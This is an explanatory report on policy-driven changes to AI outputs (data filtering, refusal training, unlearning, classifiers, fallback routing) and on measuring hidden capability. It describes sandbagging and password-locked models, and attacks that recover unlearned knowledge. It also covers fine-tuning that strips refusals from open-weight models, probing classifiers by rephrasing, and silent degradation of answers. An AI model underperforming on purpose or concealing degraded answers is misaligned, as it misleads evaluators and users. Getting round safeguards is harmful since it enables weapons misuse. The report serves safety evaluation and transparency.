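# Policy-driven changes to AI model outputs and the faithful representation of model behaviour

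## What is altered, and what a faithful account of a model requires

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developer first trains it on a large body of writing, which sets the billions of internal numbers called weights. The developer then adjusts those weights in a shorter phase called post-training, using examples and ratings of good answers. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI offer the resulting model to the public through an app or through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses. At each of these stages, the developer can change the model's output for reasons unrelated to the person asking, such as keeping weapons advice from criminals, obeying a law, holding off a competitor or satisfying a government. A policy goal is an aim of this kind, which the developer builds in and the user did not ask for.

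Most people would accept at least some policy goals, but changing a model's outputs to serve them makes it harder to know what the model can do. Someone who sees a refusal or a low test score cannot tell from that alone whether the model lacks a skill or the developer has blocked its use. A customer, a safety tester or a government would act differently in each case.

### Capability and displayed behaviour

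Capability is what a model can do when good prompting or training brings it out and nothing in the model's training or instructions steers it away from its best answer. Displayed behaviour is what users or testers see from the model as the developer serves it.

Success is much stronger evidence about a model's capability than failure is. A model that repeatedly solves new problems of some type can solve that type of problem. The main exception is when test questions have leaked. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, that even a single copy of a test in the training data can inflate the score. A model that can solve a problem may still fail because of the wording of the question, missing tools, or training that suppresses the right answer.

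Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out a model's full capability through prompting, tools or further training. The clearest demonstrations use models that researchers have deliberately trained to underperform. In password locking, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes, researchers train a model to answer correctly when a trigger string appears in the prompt and badly when it doesn't. Further training on a few correct examples restores the hidden performance. The model must already have had the knowledge, because so few examples are far too little to teach a subject from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "sandbagging" for models that do worse in tests than in other contexts, a pattern that researchers have observed in experiments.

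Even when nobody hides anything, a test score applies only to the model in a particular configuration. The weights only produce probabilities for the next piece of text. To get an answer, somebody has to choose how to sample from those probabilities, what standing instructions to put before the user's words, which tools to connect and which filters to run. Engineers call the program around the model a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that one model scored 90% on a bias test with multiple-choice options and 99% on the same questions without them. A scaffold that kept each question whole gave nearly the same results as asking the model directly. But a scaffold that split the work into pieces moved the scores of Claude Opus and Llama 4 in opposite directions on identical questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a spread of 35.6 percentage points.

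*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a similar experiment that tested one model, Claude Opus 4.7, under four scaffolds. Outside coders, who did not know which scaffold had produced each transcript, recorded a different pattern of behaviour for each scaffold. The experiment used 60 transcripts from that one model, so it is only a proof of principle. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that published capability scores reflect both what the model can do and what the scaffold lets it do. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, accordingly treats its own figures as reasonable lower bounds.

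### Where a developer can intervene

The earliest way a developer can intervene is to leave documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns about it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on filtered data, did not acquire the targeted biological knowledge, and the capability was hard to add later through hostile training. Of all the interventions, filtering the training data can most plausibly be said to remove a capability.

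Developers can also change the model's weights. In refusal training, they use post-training to make the model decline certain requests. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes this family of methods as reweighting probabilities. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P'(y \mid x)$ the same probability after training. Training lowers $P'$ for unwanted answers, but wherever $P(y \mid x) > 0$, $P'(y \mid x) > 0$ too, so those answers become rare but remain possible. This alone does not show that the model has a hidden capability, because a language model of the usual design gives every string of text some probability above zero, including correct answers on subjects absent from its training data. A hidden capability differs from an absent one in how little effort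 it takes to raise that probability again.

Unlearning aims at more than refusal. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define the target as $p^*$, the output distribution of a model that the developer has retrained from the beginning without the unwanted data. An unlearning method looks, among the distributions $\mathcal{P}$ within its reach, for the one nearest to that target:

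$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. The core method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse, so that the probability of the unwanted text falls. Whether it reaches the target is another matter. Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to produce wrong answers whenever the subject comes up. Part of their evidence is that when researchers put a "forgotten" question next to a harmless one, the model fails the harmless question as well. They also review an attack by Yuan and colleagues, who recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten material by attaching specially optimised strings to the questions. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, went inside the model. They unlearned facts in various combinations of five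 languages, then added a single correction to the internal signals while the model ran. That brought back 50% of the lost knowledge in the Qwen model and 90% in Gemma.

Recovery does not always prove that the knowledge survived. Some attacks adjust the model's numerical input directly, and Ren and colleagues report that these can make a model produce facts it has never seen. An auditor who uses such an attack also needs to run it on a model that was never given the data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sorts outcomes by depth: behavioural suppression, where the answers stop but the knowledge may persist; weakened internal representation; and true forgetting, where the model behaves like one that never had the data. The paper describes true forgetting in large language models as still an open challenge.

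A developer can also change a model's outputs at serving time, without changing its weights. The developer can add a standing instruction to the prompt telling the model to treat a subject as unknown, or alter the activations, the signals the model computes as it processes text. Ren and colleagues describe a method that finds the signals most active on bioweapons text and forces them to a negative value during each answer. Both techniques only hide the capability, which returns as soon as someone deletes the instruction or stops altering the activations.

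Filters on input and output also leave the main model unchanged. Most rely on a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags those a policy covers. Classifiers commonly over-block, which means they cause harmless requests to be refused or rerouted because they resemble forbidden ones. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that its cautious settings would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said its new safeguards act in under 5% of sessions on average. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that set them off "sometimes comically" broad. Both accounts can be right, because the safeguards may act in a small share of sessions overall but in a large share of a biologist's.

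Finally, the developer can choose which model answers. Fallback means sending a flagged request to another, usually weaker, model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Fallback leaves Fable 5's capabilities unchanged, but users don't benefit from them on those requests.

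A safeguard is any measure that limits what a deployed model gives its users. It may remove a capability or only hide it. This difference matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, because users can remove the filters and train the model to stop refusing. The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, so it measures how much capability those users could gain. With a closed model, hiding a capability can work as long as the developer keeps control of the weights and the safeguard resists attack.

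### One question, five outcomes

Adeno-associated viruses carry therapeutic genes into cells. Suppose a student of gene therapy describes a genetic change to one and asks whether its outer shell will still assemble. Anthropic gave its models a similar task, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics, and reports that its strongest models beat specialised protein software. It also warns that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A developer therefore has a reason to restrict such questions even when they are innocent, as the student's is.

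The model may not know the answer because the developer filtered virology out of the training data. In that case, the student gets an admission of ignorance or a wrong guess and correctly concludes that the model is poor at virology, even if they blame the difficulty of the subject and never suspect the filtering. But the same wrong guess can come from a model that still holds the knowledge, because Ren and colleagues note that after unlearning by gradient ascent, a model typically invents an answer to a question from the forgotten set.

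A refusal at least makes the policy visible. The student will probably infer that the model could have answered, but this may be false, because a model that declines every question about viral shells also declines the ones it would have got wrong.

When the model gives a partial answer, it explains how viral shells assemble in general and leaves out the prediction. If the answer includes a note about the omission, the student knows to look elsewhere. Otherwise, the student may assume that a textbook summary is all the model could provide.

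Silent degradation is deliberately giving a weaker answer without telling the user. The student receives a fluent, complete-looking prediction that is worse than the model could have made. Nothing in the text indicates this, so the student would naturally assume it is the model's best work. The student might then drop a good candidate, or tell colleagues that current models are useless for the problem. The student could detect the difference only by comparing the prediction with laboratory results or with output from the same model accessed another way.

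Another possibility is that a different model answers the student. This would probably happen here, because Anthropic has arranged for Fable 5 to fall back to Opus 4.8 on most requests related to biology and chemistry. How much the student can infer depends on what they are told about the switch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which reports the model's tests, safeguards and known problems at release, describes the arrangements. Anthropic's own apps show the user which model handled the query. The API by default blocks the request and gives a reason, but software companies can opt in to automatic fallback, which then appears in the data their program receives. A student using such a company's product learns of the substitution only if the company passes the information on, and is otherwise no better informed than if the model's answer had been silently degraded.

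### What users, evaluators and regulators need to know

A faithful account of a model lets readers draw correct conclusions for the decision they face, so what it must contain depends on the reader. The student deciding whether to trust a prediction needs to know which model produced it and whether anything was withheld, but has little need to know how the classifier works.

An evaluator needs to know which configuration the testers used: the model version, the scaffold, the safeguards in force and the effort spent on elicitation. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, but Anthropic released it to a small group of vetted partners with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's system card marks whether each test used Mythos 5, to show the underlying capability, or Fable 5, to match what the public gets. An outsider who tests Fable 5 with fallback switched on may be scoring responses from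 two models.

A regulator needs to know what a model could do without safeguards, because safeguards can fail and developers can withdraw them. Refusals interfere with measuring this, so developers test a helpful-only model, a version they train to follow instructions but not to refuse. Anthropic used an early helpful-only version for its expert trials on biological weapons and its automated virology tests. It did not directly compare this version with the final Mythos 5, though it expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities. The helpful-only version showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. That judgement may well be right, but the regulator still receives an estimate, which would be too low if the refusals or underperformance did affect it.

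Disclosure lets a gene therapy group plan around the fallback, by buying another tool or by applying to the programme Anthropic announced for vetted biologists, which lifts the biology safeguards. It also lets buyers compare models on the work they will do. People can object to the rerouting, as thezvi did, which is much harder when nothing shows that it happened.

The argument for telling users less is that notices help attackers. Someone probing a safeguard learns from each notice that a particular wording triggered it, and can rephrase until the notices stop. A stated reason narrows the search further. The best argument for silent degradation is that it withholds this feedback, since a failed attempt looks like a successful one. But it also withholds the feedback from users whom the safeguard catches by mistake, and they have no reason to double-check the answer. It is hard to say how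 much attackers gain from notices. Anthropic gives notices, and reports that outside testers in its bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across the board) in over 1,000 hours. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

A developer can tell users that a safeguard exists, and when it has acted, without publishing the classifier's exact boundary. The information a regulator needs about what the model can do without safeguards is harder to share safely. Publishing it in detail would also let a thief judge how valuable the weights are, and Anthropic thinks that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities. Reporting to the regulator in confidence avoids publicizing these capabilities, but then nobody else can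 check the figures.

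## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

A language model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text from websites, books and scientific papers. Filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject from the training data before pretraining begins. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens this to inherently safe design, the engineering principle of building a product without the hazard instead of adding a guard later.

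If filtering the training data removes a capability, it is the most faithful way to restrict a model, because the model's failures accurately reflect what it can do. But that depends on how much of the knowledge the filter kept out and how easily the model can get it some other way.

### How a filter works

The developer first has to choose a subject to remove, such as dangerous biology. Nobody can write a definition of that subject that a computer can apply directly, so researchers work from examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the 6.9-billion-weight models mentioned in the previous section. They started with 24,453 scientific papers as examples of what to remove and used general biology papers as examples of what to keep. The first set came from the makers of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test whose biology questions cover facts that are harmless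 in themselves but close to what someone making a weapon would need.

The next step is to score every document in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues had about 410 million documents for the main phase alone, so they began with a test that needed little compute. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from the unwanted papers, then searched every document for those terms with a simple program. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set. For each remaining document, a classifier (a small language model) estimated the probability that it belonged to the unwanted subject.

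Then the developer sets a threshold. If $D$ is the full collection, $s(d)$ the classifier's score for document $d$ and $t$ the threshold, the model trains only on

$$D_t = \{\, d \in D : s(d) \le t \,\}$$

A lower $t$ makes the filter stricter. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens (word fragments), to keep the comparison fair. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

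Dropping a whole document because of one dangerous sentence wastes the rest of the text, but keeping the document lets the sentence through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that models can learn from even short passages, as the early model GPT-2 did when it picked up basic French from scraps of French inside English documents. They therefore score individual tokens. Their milder method, masking, lets the model read a flagged token as context but gives it no training signal from predicting that token. This keeps the sentence readable, but the model may still learn something from the flagged words when it predicts the words around them. The stronger method, removal, prevents this by also replacing the token with a blank placeholder, which leaves holes in the text.

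Rathi and Radford tested the method on medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models had only 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to show any dangerous skill. They wanted the models to lose medical knowledge but keep their knowledge of biology.

### What strict and loose thresholds cost

Every filter lets some unwanted documents through and discards some harmless ones. A stricter threshold reduces the first error and increases the second. The word list that O'Brien and colleagues built is very strict if used alone. On a test set, it flagged 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. Discarding every document the list flagged removed 8.42% of documents from the main training phase and 9.36% from a shorter final phase that contained a higher share of science. When the classifier decided which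 flagged documents to discard from the final phase, the share removed fell to 4.96% at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5.

The table gives percentage scores for four of their models. Guessing would score 25% in the first two columns of results. For the second, the researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it the four options together.

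| Filter | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options not shown | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 56.05 |
| Word list alone in both phases | 35.37 | 24.44 | 55.53 |
| Word list alone, then list and classifier in the final phase | 33.99 | 26.77 | 57.88 |
| List and classifier in both phases | 35.25 | 25.74 | 57.37 |

The model trained with the strictest filter has the lowest score in the second column and also the lowest general average. On the two biothreat tests taken together, it scores only 0.6 points lower than the model trained with the loosest of the three filters, while its general average is 1.8 points lower. Each row is a single trained model, so gaps this small may be chance. Still, the table supports the conclusion that discarding a lot of extra harmless text removed very little additional biothreat knowledge.

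An overall average can hide a loss in neighbouring subjects. O'Brien and colleagues claim no apparent net loss outside biology, which is narrower than no loss at all. They print a random sample of 100 terms from their list, which includes three variants of adeno-associated virus, "memory b cells" and "inactivated vaccine". These terms suggest that people like the gene therapy student from the previous section, who works with adeno-associated viruses, would notice a loss.

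Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic measured this kind of loss in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), which set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text with the same number of examples, and varied the filtering threshold. Overly strict filtering mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant drop in those sciences or in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge, although the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds.

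Filtering tokens rather than whole documents does less damage to a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but still does some. Rathi and Radford varied their thresholds to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained models with 521 million weights on the filtered data. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the token filter removed less knowledge of biology than the document filter. Their largest token-filtered models still did slightly worse on biology questions than the unfiltered one, while performance in other sciences and the humanities was unaffected.

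The choice of classifier matters as much as the threshold and is easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds, from matching a list of names to asking the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet about each document. Sonnet did best on their test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 accounts for both missed documents and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Running Sonnet on every document was too expensive, so they used a small specialised classifier that scored 0.94 and had Sonnet check what it flagged. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages. They used the small classifier alone for their main result.

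### How much of the knowledge the filter keeps out

A score on a multiple-choice test needs to be measured from the level of guessing. Chen and colleagues calculate the share of performance that survives filtering as

$$r = \frac{a_{\text{filtered}} - a_{\text{chance}}}{a_{\text{unfiltered}} - a_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $a$ is accuracy. Their filtered model scored 30.8% on weapons questions and its unfiltered twin 33.7%, so $r = 5.8/8.7 \approx 0.67$. This is the basis of their headline reduction of 33%. The accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, and two-thirds of the above-chance performance remained. The unfiltered model, which they describe only as medium-sized, didn't know much to begin with.

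Applying the same formula to the table above gives different results for *Deep Ignorance* depending on whether the model sees the answer options. The model with the strictest filter kept about 58% of its above-chance performance when the options were shown and none when they were hidden. One reason to trust the second figure more is that a model can often guess the answer from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology test, and that three other models could all answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. The team removed those 405, but the options in some of the remaining questions may still give partial clues.

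A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To rule this out, O'Brien and colleagues further trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, after screening out the unwanted biology. Both models gained about two points on the biothreat questions, and the gap between them remained roughly ten points. This is good elicitation because it removed a possible cause of failure unrelated to biological knowledge, and the filtered model still did worse.

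Further training on the forbidden subject itself is a harder test. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that safeguards added after pretraining withstand at most several hundred steps of it, where a step is one small update to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the models remained substantially resistant throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much training as the best post-training safeguards in their comparison.

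The researchers also trained the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia articles and compared them with models that had undergone circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes harmful text. The Wikipedia training quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biothreat scores. This may be the paper's best evidence that filtering differs in kind from suppression. As with the password-locked models, knowledge that returns after training so unrelated to it must have been in the weights all along.

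Token filtering had a much larger effect on medicine than document filtering did. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. These ratios compare training compute, so they don't mean that the token-filtered model knows 7,000 times less medicine. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance.

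Document filtering performed less well in Rathi and Radford's retraining experiment than in *Deep Ignorance*. They measured how much medical text each model needed to return to the unfiltered model's level. The token-removal model needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. The subject, model size and rival method all differ from those in *Deep Ignorance*, so both results can be correct. But evidently not every document filter provides a tenfold advantage over post-training methods.

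It is doubtful how much this protects an open-weight model. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of what O'Brien and colleagues used to train each model, and they concede that someone able to run a hundred steps could cheaply run thousands. They think the real obstacle may be finding good text on the subject, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether this would delay anyone for long. Chen and colleagues left the study of further training to future work.

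### Whether the model's ignorance is a faithful signal

These results support a limited version of the claim that filtering is faithful. When a well-filtered model can't answer a factual question from memory, it usually lacks the knowledge. However, few people now use a model that relies on memory alone. Many products let the model search the web or read documents the user supplies.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt, with 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Testing a filtered model only from memory therefore understates what it can do with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the summaries, but none of the safeguards worked against further training combined with supplied documents.

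This experiment could also exaggerate the problem. The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the summary, whereas real work requires finding the right papers and combining them. Human experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a simple search turns up dangerous information, a person could find it without the model. Filtering might therefore remove much practical capability even where it fails the open-book test, but nobody has measured how much.

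A filtered model may also give false answers instead of responding that it doesn't know. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and other answers were coherent but completely false. A user who knows about the filter would discount such answers, but one who doesn't could easily be misled, even though the model is not withholding anything.

Developers can train a filtered model to decline instead, but the result depends on the type of filter. After the same training in refusing medical questions, the token-removal model declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding biology papers rewritten with false facts to the training data. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering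 alone and often raised the models' biothreat scores. Had it worked, the model would have been wrong by design, which is much harder to defend as faithful representation than filtering is.

Filters are also incomplete in ways that a developer may not notice. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold could compensate in larger models, but it would somewhat weaken their other capabilities. Text in other languages is another gap, because *Deep Ignorance* used an English web collection and much of the internet is not in English. Casper and colleagues also list as an open question whether a model can work out dangerous facts from documents that any sensible filter would approve.

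Filtering training data is poorly suited to some policy goals. Casper and colleagues conclude from the published experiments that it works for whole fields of science or engineering but does not work well for toxicity, willingness to comply with harmful requests, or some very narrow scientific topics. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a habit such as rudeness needs no special knowledge. Hacking is a difficult case because the same knowledge is used for attack and defence.

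### From small models to frontier models

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, across a roughly thirtyfold range of sizes. They warn that the trend could reverse, because more capable models learn from fewer examples. A large enough model might learn a subject from the little that the filter misses, or from a few documents returned by a search. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

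The models in *Deep Ignorance* come closest to that size, but they are weak for their size. The unfiltered model scored 43% on the biothreat questions when shown the answer options, while Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65%. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on far less text than commercial developers use, and did not train them to follow instructions.

Evidence from a commercial model is less encouraging, though hard to interpret. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that, when filtering the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the weapons filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's safety report as finding the filtering ineffective. But half of a large biology collection is still a lot of biology, so this may only show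 that mild filtering has little effect. Casper and colleagues say they can't compare such cases precisely because developers often don't publish how much data their filters removed.

### What a developer should report about a filtered model

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful material in their publications, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how, how much, or how they checked the result. Readers therefore can't tell whether a filter removed a field of knowledge or hardly touched it.

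The developer should describe the removed subject with examples of what was removed and what was kept. "Biological weapons" could mean a few thousand papers or most of virology, and a vaccine researcher needs to know which. The developer should also give the share of data removed in each phase of training, since the final phase often contains much more science. Reporting the threshold instead is not enough, because thresholds from different classifiers cannot be compared. Chen and colleagues used 0.939 with one classifier, and O'Brien and colleagues used 0.0105 with another.

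Scores on the removed subject are most informative when reported alongside the score expected from random guessing and the scores of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Training a frontier model twice just for this comparison would be too expensive. A developer could instead train two smaller models, one with the same filter and one without, and report their results, making clear that they come from smaller models. Scores on adjacent subjects should be reported separately, because averaging college biology with law and history can hide a drop in biology.

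The developer should then repeat the test on the removed subject with relevant documents supplied, and with web search if the product has it. This result may be the most important one for a regulator because it is closest to what a determined user could get from the product. For an open-weight model, the regulator also needs to know how much further training the developer tried and how far the scores recovered.

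None of this requires publishing the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out. Reporting would become more complicated if developers followed Rathi and Radford's suggestion to offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. Training the removed knowledge back into a filtered model would be fairly cheap for its developer, so both versions could come from a single pretraining run and might well share a name. Anyone publishing a score would then have to state which version it describes.

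## Refusal training in open-weight models and the gap behind it

In refusal training, the developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing them, until a refusal becomes the most likely start to its answer. The process doesn't require the model to lose the virology it learned in pretraining, which it still uses to answer a medical student's questions.

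The developer of a closed model can back up refusal training with account bans and external classifiers. Neither works on an open-weight model, because people run it on their own computers and the developer can't recall the copies. The developer has to rely on refusal training alone, and people often undo it. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a survey by Sokhansanj that found 8,608 repositories of models with modified safety training on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The modified models complied with 74–80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals. The number of repositories doesn't show how many people use these models, or for what.

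### Measuring what the refusals hide

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) published software for measuring the safety gap in open-weight models. They compare a model's effective dangerous capability with and without safeguards. This capability is the model's capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests.

The direct way to measure this capability would be to ask a model realistic questions about weapons and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous, so they measured willingness and knowledge separately.

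To measure willingness, they had a language model write 283 open-ended harmful questions about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. An automated grader classified each of the tested model's responses as compliance or refusal. The compliance rate is the share of questions the model complied with. They published the questions without answers.

The researchers measure knowledge with WMDP, the multiple-choice test of harmless questions close to weapons work. Models rarely refuse these questions, but as a further precaution, the researchers check which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as the first piece of its response, rather than waiting for it to write an answer. Even a model that is about to refuse therefore gets a score for knowledge.

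Effective dangerous capability, $E$, is then estimated as

$$E = a \times c$$

where $a$ is accuracy on the harmless test and $c$ is the compliance rate on the harmful questions. With the subscripts 0 and 1 for the model before and after the removal of its safeguards, the safety gap is

$$G = a_1 c_1 - a_0 c_0$$

In an invented example, a model answers 60% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. If someone removes the safeguards and compliance rises to 95% while accuracy stays the same, effective dangerous capability rises to 57%, so the safety gap is 54 percentage points. A tester who saw only the released model would report 3%.

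### How the gap changes with model size

Dombrowski and colleagues tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 (versions 3.1 to 3.3) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The number in each model's name gives its size in billions of weights. The table shows their biology results for the only removal technique they applied to every model. The gaps are approximate because they come from multiplying their rounded figures.

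| Model | Accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Compliance after removal | Safety gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 39% | 81% | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | −15 |
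| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% | 20% | 95% | 62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 60 |

Accuracy barely changed when the researchers removed the safeguards. It stayed at 73% for Llama 3.1 8B and 85% for Llama 3.1 405B, and only the smallest Qwen model lost more than about one percentage point. The procedure taught the models almost no biology, so the knowledge must already have been in the released weights. This is the study's best evidence that refusal training left it intact.

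Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. The largest models have much wider gaps than the smallest, but the rise isn't smooth. Llama 3.1 70B has almost the same gap as the 1B model, because it already complied with 39% of the harmful questions as released. The researchers list its results but leave it out of their charts because, they say, its points overlap with those of Llama 3.3 70B.

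Greater knowledge accounts for only part of the widening of the gap. Without safeguards, the score $E$ is about 33% for the 1B Llama and 68% for the 405B. If the larger model had complied only as often as the smaller one, it would have scored about 49%. So a little under half of the rise comes from greater knowledge, and the rest from more frequent compliance. In the Qwen family, the gap also widens because the small models refused few requests to begin with, which left little refusal for the researchers to remove, while the larger models refused most requests.

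A small gap can therefore mean that a model has little knowledge or that its safeguards were never strong. The 1.5B Qwen model has a gap of only 3 points because, as released, it already complied with three-quarters of the harmful questions. A model's label is a poor guide to the strength of its safeguards. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a standard release from the French company Mistral, complied with 95% of the 20 harmful prompts that Messenger gave it. To judge the risk from an open-weight model, a reader needs the score without safeguards as well as the gap.

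People can also weaken refusals by accident. When Dombrowski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on harmless material, as a company might to adapt it to its business, the model's compliance with the biology questions rose from 0% to as much as 86%. Such a company could then offer the model to the public without realising that it had lost most of its refusals.

When the toolkit appeared in 2025, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published little that would reveal these gaps. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that any of the three had tested their models with the safeguards removed, and no safety evaluations of DeepSeek's models.

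### Whether harmless questions overstate the danger

The toolkit measures a model's knowledge with harmless questions and uses the result to estimate how well the model would answer dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overstates the danger if the model is worse at the dangerous questions.

The probability that a model both complies with a dangerous request and answers it correctly is

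$$P(\text{comply}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{comply})$$

The toolkit measures the first factor fairly directly. For the second, it substitutes accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions, which is likely to be too high because choosing the right fact from a list is easier than writing out a procedure that works. The formula also counts lucky guesses, so a model that knew no biology and complied with every request would score 25%. It also doesn't account for any damage done by removing the safeguards. When another model rated answers to 100 trivia questions, the 1B Llama's score fell from 80% to 58% after the removal, while the 405B model's fell only from 97% to 92%.

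The objection has less force against the comparison between the two versions of a model. Suppose its true accuracy on dangerous questions is $ka$, where $k$ is a fraction below 1 that is the same before and after. Both scores shrink by the factor $k$, and so does the gap. If $a$ itself doesn't change, the share of the unrestricted model's capability that the safeguards conceal is

$$\frac{ka\,c_1 - ka\,c_0}{ka\,c_1} = 1 - \frac{c_0}{c_1}$$

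and $k$ cancels out. For Llama 3.1 405B this share is about 96%, however badly the harmless questions overstate its knowledge. The finding that the gap widens with size is less secure, because $k$ could vary between models. If small models do disproportionately badly on dangerous questions, the true gap widens faster than the measured one. If large models gain more from clues in the answer options, it widens more slowly.

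The measure could also be too low, because the models had no search tool in the toolkit's knowledge test and the researchers didn't train them to be better at biology, as a capable attacker might.

Dombrowski and colleagues add that two model families aren't enough to establish a general pattern. The models they tested also had only ordinary safety training. Some researchers have designed safeguards to resist later changes to the weights, and the toolkit's results don't show how large the gap would be for a model with such safeguards, although other researchers have found them fairly brittle.

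### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI was freer to test the dangerous case directly because it could keep its questions and altered models private. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the experiment, which used a near-final copy of the larger of the two gpt-oss models. The imagined attacker has technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

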